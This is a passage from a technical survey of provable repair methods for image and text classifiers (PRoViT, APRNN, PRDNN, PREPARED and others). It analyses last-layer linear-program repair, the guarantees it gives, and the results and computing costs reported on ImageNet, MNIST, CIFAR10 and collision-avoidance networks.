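The size of the change to the head does allow a proof about images that nobody listed. Take any image with feature vector v, and let a be the label the old network gave it. For a rival label i, let D be the change in the column of a minus the change in the column of i, and let β be the same difference for the biases. Then

new lead = old lead + v · D + β.

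The product v · D cannot be below −‖v‖₂‖D‖₂, so the image keeps its label if

old lead > ‖v‖₂‖D‖₂ + |β| for every rival i.

Running the new network is simpler than using the bound when the owner already has the image. The bound is useful for unseen images, but only if the owner has a limit on ‖v‖₂ that holds for every possible input.

In a standard vision transformer, the layer normalization before the head provides one. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squares of the 768 entries average at most 1, so the normalized vector has a length of at most √768, or about 27.7. The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. If S is the largest factor in absolute value and t is the list of offsets,

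‖v‖₂ ≤ 27.7·S + ‖t‖₂.

This holds for a foggy sign, a cat or random noise.

Suppose S is 1, the offsets are zero, and PRoViT has repaired street signs and traffic lights, changing each of the two columns by a vector of length 0.05 and each bias by 0.01. If the old network labeled an image "cat", the only competing labels whose logits have changed are "street sign" and "traffic light", and the threshold is 27.7 × 0.05 + 0.01, or about 1.4. The new network will still label the image "cat" if the old logit for "cat" was more than 1.4 above the old logits for both of these labels. If the old network labeled an image "street sign", the threshold is 1.4 against the 998 unchanged labels but 2.8 against "traffic light", because both columns changed.

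In the same example, no entry of the normalized vector can exceed 27.7 in absolute value. If the changes to a column have a 1-norm of T, then on any image the logit for that label moves by at most 27.7·T plus the change in its bias. The solver minimizes T, which provably lowers the limit on how far the repair can move the logit. The threshold can also preserve earlier proofs. If a verifier showed before the repair that the correct label leads by at least 2 throughout some region, and the threshold for every rival is 1.4, the repaired network is also correct on that region.

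The guarantee does not cover images whose leads are below the threshold. Many of them will keep their labels anyway, because the bound assumes the worst case, in which the feature vector points directly against the change in the weights. The bound does not give the number of labels that change, so that number has to be measured.

Convolutional networks such as ResNet152 and VGG19 have no layer normalization before the head. Their features are still bounded because pixel values are bounded, but the owner would have to propagate interval bounds through the whole backbone to find a limit. After that many layers, the limit would probably be too large to protect any image.

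## Experiments on ImageNet classifiers with finite repair sets

### Fifty images with APRNN

In 2023, Tao and colleagues used APRNN to repair two convolutional ImageNet classifiers, ResNet152 with 60 million parameters and VGG19 with 144 million. They ran four repairs, each on 50 images that the network had misclassified. Two repairs used photographs from Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of 7,500 images that ImageNet classifiers commonly get wrong, and two used photographs with artificial fog at the third of ImageNet-C's five severity levels.

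APRNN changed a convolutional layer in the final block of ResNet152 and a fully connected layer near the end of VGG19, neither of which is strictly the last layer. The table gives drawdown and generalization in percentage points.

| Repair | Time | Drawdown | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, natural adversarial examples | 49 min | 1.33 | – |
| VGG19, natural adversarial examples | 61 min | 0.72 | – |
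| ResNet152, fog | 44 min | 1.32 | 19 |
| VGG19, fog | 32 min | 0.02 | 23 |

The older tool PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks.

Drawdown was measured on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so 0.01 percentage points is five images. After the fog repair, ResNet152 classified 660 fewer of them correctly and VGG19 10 fewer. Generalization was measured on only 200 images, which showed the 50 photographs from the repair set in thinner and thicker fog. ResNet152 classified 38 more of these correctly after repair, and VGG19 46 more. Because the test reused the repair set's photographs, it provides little evidence of how well the repairs generalize to new ones.

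### PRoViT's repair sets

A year later, Nawas and colleagues used PRoViT's linear program to repair sets of up to 10,000 images in under an hour. They ran it on the same kind of machine, with two 16-core processors, 384 GB of memory and one graphics card. Their main experiment used two vision transformers, ViT-L/32 and DeiT, which classify 77.0% and 81.7% of the validation images correctly.

ImageNet-C consists of altered versions of ImageNet's validation photographs, 50 for each label. The researchers chose 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 labels at random. For each label, they put five photographs in the repair set and kept the other 45 to measure generalization. They made 100 versions of each photograph by combining four disturbances (fog, frost, snow and excess brightness), five severities and five rotations of up to 10 degrees either way. Each label therefore contributed 500 images to the repair set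 and 4,500 to the generalization set. Before the repair, the networks classified 16% to 24% of the repair images correctly.

The next table compares PRoViT's three variants. Each cell gives drawdown, generalization and time.

| Network and repair set | Linear program | Fine-tuning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32, 2,000 images, 4 labels | 0.01 / 43.8 / 440 s | 0.22 / 53.4 / 537 s | 0.08 / 49.1 / 541 s |
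| ViT-L/32, 6,000 images, 12 labels | 0.01 / 35.3 / 1,598 s | 1.05 / 42.1 / 1,230 s | 0.39 / 41.7 / 1,834 s |
| ViT-L/32, 10,000 images, 20 labels | 0.02 / 31.7 / 3,095 s | 3.24 / 36.2 / 3,960 s | 0.74 / 37.8 / 3,576 s |
| DeiT, 2,000 images, 4 labels | −0.01 / 44.8 / 386 s | 0.28 / 54.3 / 2,282 s | −0.01 / 50.0 / 535 s |
| DeiT, 6,000 images, 12 labels | 0.00 / 34.8 / 1,317 s | 1.43 / 41.7 / 1,944 s | 0.14 / 40.4 / 1,761 s |
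| DeiT, 10,000 images, 20 labels | 0.05 / 31.5 / 2,576 s | 4.33 / 35.8 / 3,050 s | 0.62 / 37.5 / 3,291 s |

Every repaired network classified its whole repair set correctly. The linear program caused almost no measurable loss of validation accuracy at any repair set size. On the largest set, ViT-L/32 misclassified a net 10 more validation images and DeiT 25 more, compared with 1,620 and 2,165 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning generalized better than the linear program, by about 10 points with four labels and about four points with 20. With 20 labels, the combined variant did better than fine-tuning on both measures, with 370 and 310 more validation images misclassified. An owner who cares most about ordinary photographs would choose the linear program, but the combination would add about six points of generalization for an owner who can accept a few hundred new errors in 50,000.

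### A hundred photographs

The 10,000 images in the largest repair set come from only 100 photographs, five for each of 20 labels. A repair of the head always exists if the extended feature vectors are linearly independent, and with ViT-L/32's 1,024 features, those of 100 unrelated photographs almost certainly would be. The other versions of each photograph need the same label as the original and make the task harder only to the extent that fog or rotation changes their features. A set of 10,000 different photographs could be much harder to separate, and this experiment doesn't show that a repair of the head would exist for such a set.

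The generalization sets also contain few distinct photographs. With four labels, the 18,000 test images come from 180 photographs, and with 20 labels, the 90,000 come from 900. Generalization seems to depend on which labels are used as well. In both networks and all three variants, it falls sharply from four labels to eight and then rises by two or three points at 12, which would be odd if only the number of labels mattered.

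A more serious gap is that all the generalization images have labels from the repair set. The drawdown images cover all 1,000 labels, but they are ordinary photographs without artificial fog or snow, so neither set contains, say, a foggy photograph of a cat. Suppose a repair made the head answer "street sign" or "traffic light" whenever the features suggest fog. It would score well on foggy signs and lights and harm few clear photographs, so both measures would look good even though it got most other foggy scenes wrong.

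The results are compatible with PRoViT's repairs having partly taught the head to pick one of the repaired labels for every disturbed image, but there is no direct evidence of this. A head that had learned only to do this would be right by chance 25% of the time with four labels and 5% with 20. Generalization does fall as labels are added, although more labels also make the real task harder. Running the repaired network on the disturbed photographs of other labels already in ImageNet-C would show whether the repairs had this effect.

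### How low drawdown can coexist with serious harm

Each label has 50 validation images, or 0.1% of the total. A network that stopped recognizing one label altogether would therefore lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Nawas and colleagues report only the average over all labels, so the results for individual labels could vary widely.

The combined variant's drawdown of 0.74 points on ViT-L/32 amounts to 370 lost answers. If these were spread evenly, most labels would lose one image or none. If they all fell on the ten labels most similar to the repaired ones, each would lose 37 of its 50 images. The network is right on about 38 images per label on average, so it would hardly recognize those ten labels any more. The true pattern is probably between these extremes. With the linear program alone, new errors on other labels can occur only where a repaired label's score overtakes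 the right one's, which is most likely for similar objects. The owner of the foggy-sign network should therefore check labels such as parking meters and shop signs first.

Corrected answers can also offset new errors. The 20 repaired labels account for 1,000 validation images, including the undisturbed originals of the 100 photographs in the repair set. If accuracy on these labels was average, ViT-L/32 was wrong on about 230 of the 1,000 before the repair. The linear program may have corrected many of them by raising the scores of these labels. Its net loss of 10 correct answers could then be about 240 new errors minus 230 corrections. Even 240 errors would be only about 0.5% of the 49,000 images with other labels, so the linear program's average damage is small, though how that damage is distributed is uncertain.

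In the benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz, language-model agents mostly edited the final layer. Li and colleagues report that accuracy after these edits stayed three to four points below that of the unedited network. The agents' tasks differed from PRoViT's, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show that changing only the head can still reduce accuracy.

### The reduced program against the standard one

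Nawas and colleagues compared the two linear programs on a third vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using smaller repair sets. Each label again contributed five photographs, but these were altered only with fog or excess brightness and were not rotated, which gives 50 images per label. The table shows the times and generalization of both programs.

| Images | Labels | Standard: time | Reduced: time | Standard: generalization | Reduced: generalization |
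|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1,580 s | 17 s | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 400 | 8 | 9,725 s | 139 s | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| 700 | 14 | 28,115 s | 261 s | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| 800 | 16 | out of memory | 304 s | – | 11.4 |
| 2,000 | 40 | out of memory | 1,423 s | – | 11.7 |

With 700 images, the standard program took almost eight hours and the reduced one took less than four and a half minutes, which made it 108 times faster. The quality of the repairs was nearly the same. On all seven sets that both programs could handle, the reduced program kept one to three more validation images correct, and its generalization was either equal or less than 0.2 points worse. With 2,000 images, the reduced program's drawdown was 0.12 points, or 60 validation images.

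Neither repair generalized at all on the two-label set, which is the closest to the case of street signs and traffic lights, possibly because ViT-B/16 already recognized most images with those two labels, leaving little to gain. The gains of around 12 points on the larger sets were also far below the 32 to 45 points in the main experiment, where the images were rotated and could have snow or frost. Generalization depends on how badly the network did beforehand, so the gain in one experiment can't be used to predict the gain in another.

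Nawas and colleagues also cut ViT-L/32 and DeiT down to the first 50 ImageNet labels, to make the standard program manageable at up to 2,000 images. The reduced program was two to nine times faster. Most of the repairs were again alike, with one large exception. On DeiT with 1,200 images and 12 labels, the standard program lost 8.0 points of accuracy and the reduced program lost 0.9. The validation set for these labels has 2,500 images, so the standard program gave 200 fewer correct answers after repair and the reduced program 23 fewer. Yet the standard program's change can't have been larger than the reduced program's. Choosing the smaller change is therefore an unreliable way to limit harm, even on a network where it usually works well.

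### Four hundred labels

PRoViT's savings depend on the repair set having few labels. To test how many labels the method could handle, Nawas and colleagues switched to a machine with 1.5 TB of memory and faster processors, and repaired five foggy images for each of 100 to 400 labels. The results for ViT-L/32 were as follows.

| Labels | Images | Linear program | Fine-tuning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
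| 100 | 500 | 0.9 h | 14 s | 0.4 h |
| 200 | 1,000 | 8.4 h | 28 s | 4.0 h |
| 300 | 1,500 | 19.1 h | 40 s | 11.0 h |
| 400 | 2,000 | 42.1 h | 53 s | 31.1 h |

The linear program took 151,557 seconds with 400 labels. With four labels, it repaired the same number of images in 440 seconds, even though it ran on the slower machine. For DeiT, the repair with 400 labels took 85,273 seconds, or almost 24 hours.

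The long computation did keep the damage small. With 400 labels on ViT-L/32, the linear program lost 60 validation images, while fine-tuning lost 2,855. But its generalization was only 5.4 points, against 11.5 for fine-tuning. The combined variant is hard to justify here. It generalized about as well as fine-tuning, at 11.4 points, but after 31 hours of computing it still lost 2,650 images, only 205 fewer than fine-tuning, which finishes in under a minute.

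This time, the five images per label are different photographs, all with the same severity of fog. The 2,000 images therefore show 2,000 separate scenes, twenty times as many as in the largest set of the main experiment. The result on this smaller set is more impressive evidence of how much a head can repair when the backbone is frozen.

### What drives the cost

Suppose the backbone produces p features, the repair set has s images, and k different labels occur in it. The reduced program has

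k(p + 1) unknowns, sk conditions and s(2k − 1)(p + 1) coefficients,

if no feature is zero, again leaving out the unknowns for the norm. Giving every logit its own unknown, instead of writing it out in full, roughly halves the number of coefficients, because the program then needs each weighted sum only once.

The number of coefficients grows in proportion to the feature width, the number of images and the number of labels. A repair set with a fixed number of images per label therefore takes four times as much storage when the number of labels doubles. The next table applies the formulas to five of the runs above and gives the corresponding count for the standard program.

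| Run | Unknowns | Coefficients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard program, 700 images | 769,000 | 1.1 billion | 7.8 h |
| ViT-B/16, 14 labels, 700 images | 10,766 | 15 million | 4 min |
| ViT-L/32, 20 labels, 10,000 images | 20,500 | 400 million | 52 min |
| ViT-L/32, 100 labels, 500 images | 102,500 | 102 million | 55 min (faster machine) |
| ViT-L/32, 400 labels, 2,000 images | 410,000 | 1.6 billion | 42 h (faster machine) |

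Memory use grows with the number of coefficients. The standard program failed on a 384 GB machine soon after passing a billion coefficients, and Nawas and colleagues say that memory limited them to five images per label in the 400-label test. Running time is harder to predict. The run with 10,000 images has four times as many coefficients as the run with 100 labels, yet took slightly less time on a slower machine. This suggests that adding labels increases running time more than adding images does, at least when many of the images are versions of the same photograph. The number of unknowns doesn't predict running time any better, because the standard program had nearly twice as many as the 400-label run and finished in a fifth of the time. Perhaps the solver could leave most of the standard program's columns untouched, as only 14 labels needed correcting.

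The size of the backbone affects these formulas only through the width of its output, because the owner runs it only once for each image. *CanViT* (2026) does the same in ordinary training, fitting linear ImageNet heads to five frozen backbones by going through stored feature vectors repeatedly, without running the backbones or loading the images again. If the owner also stores the features of the 50,000 validation images, they can measure the drawdown of any candidate head in seconds.

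### The same program on a current large backbone

The largest network in PRoViT's experiments, ViT-L/32, has about 300 million parameters. The backbone Meta released with *DINOv3* (2025) has about 7 billion parameters and produces 4,096 features. Its developers trained it without labels and designed it to be used frozen, with small task-specific parts on top. With a linear head on its class token, it correctly classifies 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images. It is therefore a natural candidate for last-layer repair.

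A head with 4,096 features and 1,000 labels has 4,097,000 weights and biases. The linear programs would have these sizes:

| Repair set | Unknowns | Conditions | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 labels, 2,000 images | 16,388 | 8,000 | 57 million |
| 20 labels, 10,000 images | 81,940 | 200,000 | 1.6 billion |
| 400 labels, 2,000 images | 1,638,800 | 800,000 | 6.5 billion |
| Standard program, 2,000 images | 4,097,000 | 1,998,000 | 16.4 billion |

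The four-label program is smaller than several that PRoViT solved in under an hour. The 20-label program has about as many coefficients as the largest program PRoViT solved, and a fifth as many unknowns. At 12 bytes for each coefficient and its position, the 20-label program takes 19 GB to store, and a solver needs several times that much memory to solve it. Storage alone takes 79 GB for the 400-label program and 196 GB for the standard one. Repairs of a few labels should therefore be practical on a large server, but repairs of hundreds would probably take many days, if the solver finished at all.

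Running the backbone would take little compute. DINOv3 divides an image into 1,024 patches at the resolution its developers used, and each patch takes about two operations per parameter, so an image takes roughly 14 trillion operations. A graphics card that sustains 300 trillion operations per second would compute the features of 10,000 images in about eight minutes, and the features would take up only 164 MB.

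The wider output should also make more repair sets solvable, because up to 4,097 images can have linearly independent extended features, against 769 for ViT-B/16. There may be less to gain, however, because DINOv3 had the lowest error on ImageNet-C of all the models its developers compared. A repair for fog would start from much higher accuracy than it did in the networks that recognized a fifth of their repair images. An owner with less hardware could choose a smaller DINOv3 model. *CanViT* reports 81.4% accuracy for a linear head on the smallest DINOv3 vision transformer, about the same as the ViT-B/16 that PRoViT repaired.

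No provable repair of image labels on a backbone of this size appears to have been published by December 2026. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), by Tao and Thakur, two of PRoViT's developers, is the nearest work at ImageNet scale. Their tool, ProGrad, also solves a linear program, but it constrains a network's explanations rather than its labels. These explanations are Grad-CAM maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a label's score. For images with artificial noise, ProGrad forces the map to match that of the clean original within a set tolerance.

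On ResNet152, ProGrad did this for 100 images in 22 minutes and for 1,000 images from 200 labels in 3 hours and 51 minutes, with a looser tolerance for the larger set. Accuracy on the validation images fell from 78.31% to 78.08% after the 100-image edit and to 77.43% after the 1,000-image edit, net losses of 115 and 440 images. The tool also edited two language models, the larger with 1.7 billion parameters, in about half an hour at most, so that their explanations of up to 200 sentences met similar constraints. Provable editing has thus been applied to networks with more than a billion parameters, though for a different kind of guarantee.

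PRoViT's 2024 results still seem to be the largest for provable repair of labels on ImageNet, and other recent work stays at or below that scale. In Tao and Thakur's 2024 work on editing for whole regions, the image classifiers use the small pictures of CIFAR10 and TinyImageNet. In 2026, Hsu and colleagues repaired between 47 and 108 texts at a time. Li and colleagues worked with full-size ImageNet classifiers that year, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but their agent's repairs come without proofs.

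## Experiments on whole regions of inputs

Region repair has been tried on much smaller networks than those used for finite repairs on ImageNet, and some of the methods change the backbone. The earliest experiments used PRDNN to edit one layer at a time, either the head or an earlier one, and included a small version of the foggy-sign problem.

### Lines from clear to foggy digits

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a three-layer classifier for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, which are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network has 88,010 parameters. It recognised 96.5% of clean digits but only 19.5% of digits with artificial fog. Each region was the line between a clean digit and its foggy version, and every image on that line had to get the digit's label. Editing only the last layer gave these results, with drawdown and generalization in percentage points:

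| Lines | Key points | Drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,730 | 5.7 | 32.1 | 1.7 s |
| 25 | 4,314 | 5.5 | 38.3 | 3.7 s |
| 50 | 8,354 | 5.9 | 44.5 | 8.0 s |
| 100 | 16,024 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18.4 s |

PRDNN lists a corner twice when two linear pieces share it, so the 16,024 key points come from about 8,000 pieces, or 80 per line. Without the duplicates, a linear program for the head alone could have been about half as large. Finding the pieces took one second, and the solver took 12.9 of the 18.4 seconds.

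A drawdown of 5.9 points means a net loss of 590 correct answers on 10,000 clean digits. Repairing the first ten lines caused most of this loss, and repairing 90 more added little. Editing the middle layer instead reduced the drawdown for 100 lines to 2.4 points, but it took 11 minutes and generalization was slightly lower, at 42.9 points.

Fine-tuning the whole network on points sampled from the same 100 lines took 1.6 seconds. With the better of two learning rates, it beat the head repair on both measures, with a drawdown of 3.2 points and a generalization of 60.0. With the other learning rate, the run on 50 lines ended with accuracy near chance. Fine-tuning gives no guarantee about the images between the sampled points, so the advantage of the linear program in this experiment is that it does.

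### Slices of a collision-avoidance network

The second PRDNN experiment used a collision-avoidance network with seven layers and 13,350 parameters. The network takes five numbers as input and outputs one of five instructions. A safety rule allows only two of these instructions in a five-dimensional region, and the network sometimes violated the rule. Since PRDNN cannot handle five dimensions, Sotoudeh and Thakur took ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations.

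The slices produced more than 150,000 key points, and repairing the head took 21.2 seconds. The repaired network was still correct at all 5,466 test points where the original was correct. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the repair set (94.7%). Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of these violations, but it made the network wrong at 650 of the points where it had been correct, and after 78 minutes the network still did not fit all of its training points.

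PRDNN could repair only the head, because the linear program had no solution for any other layer. Those layers might still have been able to meet the safety rule, since PRDNN imposes a stricter rule that also requires the repaired network to keep the old network's preference between the two permitted instructions at each key point.

The guarantee also covers only the ten two-dimensional slices, which have no volume in the five-dimensional input space, so almost every real situation lies outside them. After the repair, 290 of the test violations remained. The stricter rule can also leave gaps between key points, as explained earlier.

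### Seven corners in a space of 784 pixels

APRNN handles regions with more dimensions, but it changes the backbone. Tao and colleagues tested it on a nine-layer digit classifier with 150,210 parameters. They took five foggy images of the digit 8 that the network had misclassified and rotated each to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees. Each region consisted of all weighted averages of one image's seven rotated versions, and the repaired network had to label every image in the region as an 8.

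The repair took 59 seconds and could change the weights of eight of the nine layers.

Each region has at most six dimensions, because the seven proportions that define a point in it must add up to 1, so any six determine the seventh. Tao and colleagues call the regions 784-dimensional because each image has 784 pixels, but the number of pixels affects only the size of the first layer. APRNN imposes its conditions at the corners of the five regions, which have 35 corners in total.

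Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 97.5% on other foggy eights rotated in the same way, and from 35.8% to 99.3% on the original five eights rotated in steps of one degree. The second result is below 100% because most of these rotations lie outside the regions. Averaging the images of a digit at 0 and 10 degrees gives two overlapping digits, not the digit at 5 degrees.

Accuracy on clean digits rose by 0.07 points. However, both sets of foggy test images contained only eights, so a network that called every foggy digit an 8 would have done just as well on them. Testing foggy images of other digits would have shown whether the repaired network was doing this.

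### Boxes and their corners

APRNN also repaired the collision-avoidance network on whole five-dimensional regions, which in one experiment were 24 boxes with 32 corners each. That repair took 56 seconds and could change the weights of every layer. The repaired network obeyed five safety rules throughout the boxes and at all 169,625 test points outside them where the original had broken a rule. But it broke a rule at 0.60% of about 284 million points where the original had broken none.

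A second repair covered every valid input to which the five rules apply. Tao and colleagues divided this space into 27,600 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles, with six corners each. APRNN, which could change the weights of five of the seven layers, took 102 seconds. The repaired network is proven never to break any of the five rules, a much broader guarantee than the ten slices could give.

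This proof may have a drawback, though, because APRNN makes the network linear on every simplex. Neighbouring simplices share corners, and at a shared corner a ReLU can't be both on and off unless its argument is zero. The repaired network may therefore have become linear over large parts of the space. Tao and colleagues don't report the drawdown for this repair, so its effect on the network's ordinary advice is unknown.

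On images, the number of corners soon limits what can be repaired. In another test on a three-layer digit classifier, the network had to label one foggy digit correctly while a few of its pixels varied by up to 0.1 each. With 16 varying pixels, the box has 65,536 corners, and the repair took 13,193 seconds (over three and a half hours). In this test, APRNN kept the head's weights fixed, changed the weights of the first two layers, and could change all the biases.

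A box that lets all 784 pixels vary has 2^784 corners, far too many for APRNN to list. Grouping the pixels into blocks, with all pixels in a block changing by the same amount, reduces the dimension. With 14 blocks, which give 16,384 corners, the repair took 18,552 seconds.

### Parametric linear relaxation

PREPARED, Tao and Thakur's 2024 tool, bounds each neuron with an interval instead of using the region's corners. This is difficult because the solver has yet to choose the weights, and the bounds must then hold for every input in the region. The usual linear bounds for a ReLU require fixed limits on its argument, which don't exist while the weights before the ReLU can still change.

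The tool's *parametric linear relaxation* writes the bounds as linear conditions on the unknown weights. Suppose a feature h lies between 1 and 3 and its weight is w. The largest possible value of hw is 3w if w is positive and w if it is negative. An extra unknown V is therefore a valid upper bound if

V ≥ w and V ≥ 3w.

A lower bound must be at most w and at most 3w. These conditions are linear and lose nothing, since the smallest permitted V is exactly the largest value of hw. The method works through the network as follows:

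1. A verifier computes an interval for every number that enters the first edited layer. The layers before it stay frozen.
2. For every weight in that layer, the program adds an upper and a lower bound like those above. Adding them up, together with the bias, bounds each neuron.
3. If a ReLU follows, its upper bound must be at least zero and at least the upper bound of its argument. Its lower bound is the lower bound of its argument times a fixed number between 0 and 1.
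4. In later layers, the intervals themselves depend on unknowns. Multiplying them by unknown weights would make the program quadratic, so only the biases of these layers can change.
5. The bounds on the logits must satisfy the required property.

The program grows with the size of the edited layers but not with the number of corners. When only the head is edited, the backbone stays frozen and the repair is done on a box-shaped enclosure.

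The published program is stricter than the exact condition for a box because it bounds each logit separately. If the correct logit is 2h and the other logit is h, with h again between 1 and 3, the correct logit is always larger, by h. But the lower bound on the correct logit is 2 and the upper bound on the other is 3, so the program rejects this head. It would accept the head if it bounded the difference between the two logits, as the earlier box condition does.

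### Every pixel of a small photograph

Tao and Thakur applied PREPARED to two convolutional networks. For each network, they took 50 foggy photographs that it had misclassified and required the repaired network to give the right label throughout a box in which every pixel value could vary. They allowed the tool to edit as far back as the fifth-last layer, but they report results from editing only the last one. *Certified accuracy* in the table is the share of test images for which a verifier can prove the right label throughout such a box.

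| | CIFAR10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17.2 million | 51.9 million |
| Pixel values per image | 3,072 | 12,288 |
| Largest change to each value | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
| Boxes repaired | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Accuracy before and after | 79.24%, 75.25% | 28.85%, 28.16% |
| Certified accuracy before and after | 75.77%, 71.45% | 20.46%, 16.80% |
| Time | 88 s | 663 s |

This is the closest result to a region repair of a large vision model that changes only the head. The drawdown was 4.0 points on CIFAR10 and 0.7 on TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, the repair that proved 50 new boxes also lowered certified accuracy by 3.7 points, nearly a fifth of its previous value.

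Both networks came from earlier work that trained them to have tight bounds, which is much of the reason their boxes are small enough for this method. A CIFAR10 box has a radius of only half a brightness step, so it contains no other image that an ordinary file could store.

APRNN also edited the last layer, but it provably gave the correct label on only 5 of the 50 CIFAR10 boxes and 12 of the TinyImageNet boxes. Fine-tuning can also repair regions if a verifier checks the network and training continues until the proof succeeds. The fastest such method repaired all 50 CIFAR10 boxes in 15 seconds, but accuracy fell to 57.38%.

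PREPARED has also repaired the head of a twelve-layer transformer that classifies text. The regions were boxes around the numerical representations of 66 sentences, allowing changes of up to 0.0001. The repair took 981 seconds and lowered accuracy from 84.07% to 83.52%. This shows that the method can work when the backbone uses self-attention, but the test was easy because the verifier had already certified 60 of the 66 sentences, and Tao and Thakur had included only sentences it could handle.

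### Patches beside the network

*ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trains small extra networks, called patches, and adds their outputs to the logits, leaving the backbone and head unchanged. Each patch belongs to a box around one image, and a hard-coded check switches it on when an input falls inside that box. Training continues until linear bounds prove that the correct label has the highest logit throughout the box, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

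In the provable version, the patches act on pixels. On three digit classifiers, training patches for 1,000 boxes took between 12 and 21 minutes. Each of the 784 pixels could vary, by up to 0.3 in the hardest tests. The reported success rate measures how many attack images were corrected, not how many boxes were proved. On the smallest network with the largest boxes, between one and four of the listed attacks still succeeded in each run, so the proof must have failed for the boxes containing them.

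For two larger CIFAR-10 networks, VGG19 and ResNet18, the patches act on features. Computing bounds guaranteed to contain the features of every image in an input box would have taken too long, so Chi and colleagues sampled images from each input box and drew the smallest box around their features. Other images in the input box can have features outside the feature box, so the repair has no provable guarantee, as they acknowledge. Computing patches for 1,000 images, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, took about an hour and a half. A strong automated attack then failed on all of them, which is good evidence of robustness.

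### The distance to ImageNet

None of these region repairs used a full-size ImageNet classifier. Tao and Thakur ran PREPARED on benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition, where it repaired all 423 single violations they tried, each within 45 seconds. They had to leave out VGG16 because computing bounds for its intermediate layers used up the memory of a machine with 384 GB and a 48 GB graphics card. The memory ran out before the tool reached the linear program, so a smaller program for the head would not have helped.

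The table compares the scale of the experiments. "Head" means that the backbone stayed frozen.

| Method | Network | Layers edited | Regions | Dimension of each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | Digits, 3 layers | Head | 100 lines | 1 | 18 s |
| PRDNN | Collision avoidance, 7 layers | Head | 10 slices | 2 | 21 s |
| APRNN | Digits, 9 layers | Weights of 8 layers | 5 hulls of 7 images | At most 6 | 59 s |
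| APRNN | Collision avoidance, 7 layers | Weights of all layers | 24 boxes | 5 | 56 s |
| APRNN | Collision avoidance, 7 layers | Weights of 5 layers | 27,600 simplices | 5 | 102 s |
| APRNN | Digits, 3 layers | Weights of first 2 layers | 1 box | 16 | 3.7 h |
| PREPARED | CIFAR10, 17.2 million parameters | Head | 50 boxes | 3,072 | 88 s |
| PREPARED | TinyImageNet, 51.9 million parameters | Head | 50 boxes | 12,288 | 11 min |
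| PREPARED | Text transformer, 12 layers | Head | 66 boxes | Not stated | 16 min |
| AdvRepair | Digits, three networks | None, patches added | 1,000 boxes | 784 | 12–21 min |
| AdvRepair, no guarantee | CIFAR-10, VGG19 and ResNet18 | None, patches added | 1,000 boxes | 3,072 | About 1.5 h |

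## Experiments comparing the last layer with other layers and architectures

Changing only the head can correct a model's predictions on thousands of images, but changing another layer might correct them with less damage. Researchers have compared repairing the head with fine-tuning the whole network, repairing other single layers and repairing the backbone, and their results conflict.

### Fine-tuning every layer

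The main evidence for PRoViT's choice of layer is a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. Nawas and colleagues ran gradient descent on all the parameters of ViT-L/32 and DeiT until each network classified its whole repair set correctly or 20,000 seconds had passed. They used the repair sets from their main experiment, which had 500 altered images per label.

| Network and labels | Drawdown | Validation images still right | Validation images with repaired labels | Generalization | Time |
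|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32, 4 labels | 76.80 | 86 | 200 | 24.7 | 8,502 s |
| ViT-L/32, 8 labels | 76.77 | 101 | 400 | 8.3 | 12,633 s |
| ViT-L/32, 12 labels | 76.66 | 156 | 600 | 8.4 | 18,869 s |
| DeiT, 4 labels | 81.51 | 116 | 200 | 36.2 | 2,681 s |
| DeiT, 8 labels | 81.39 | 176 | 400 | 17.2 | 9,853 s |

Fine-tuning ran out of time with more labels. Fine-tuning only the head never lost more than 4.33 points, and it generalized 18 to 34 points better on these five repair sets.

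The fully fine-tuned networks classified fewer than 200 of the 50,000 validation images correctly. A network that chose only among four repaired labels could get at most 200 right, so these counts are consistent with the networks having stopped using the other labels. They had not learned the repaired labels well either. ViT-L/32 correctly classified at most 86 (43%) of the 200 ordinary photographs with its four repaired labels, whereas its average accuracy over all labels had previously been 77%.

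Such severe damage suggests a poor learning rate or too many steps, but Nawas and colleagues do not report their settings. Other whole-network fine-tuning has done far less harm. When Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned a digit classifier on points from 100 lines between clear and foggy digits, its accuracy fell by 31.4 percentage points with a learning rate of 0.05 but only 3.2 with 0.01. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of two text transformers, BERT and DistilBERT, until they classified every text in the repair set correctly. Accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on one task and 12 to 18 on another. Unlike PRoViT's baseline, their fine-tuning also used several hundred texts outside the repair set as examples of behaviour to preserve.

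*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 repair methods under one experimental setup. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model improved accuracy more than methods that change particular layers. However, many of the whole-model methods use the original training data, and the study did not test PRDNN, APRNN or PRoViT.

PRoViT's comparison shows that fine-tuning a whole transformer only on altered images can ruin it, and that freezing the backbone prevented this. Editing inner layers could still work well with better settings or with ordinary photographs in the training data.

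### Repairing one layer at a time

Sotoudeh and Thakur made a more direct comparison with SqueezeNet, a convolutional ImageNet classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters. They kept only nine of its labels, on which it was 93.6% accurate. The repair sets came from 752 natural adversarial examples with those labels, of which it classified 18.6% correctly. They used PRDNN to repair each of ten layers separately, which gave these drawdowns:

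| Images | Layers repaired | Best layer | Worst layer | Fine-tuning all layers, better setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 |
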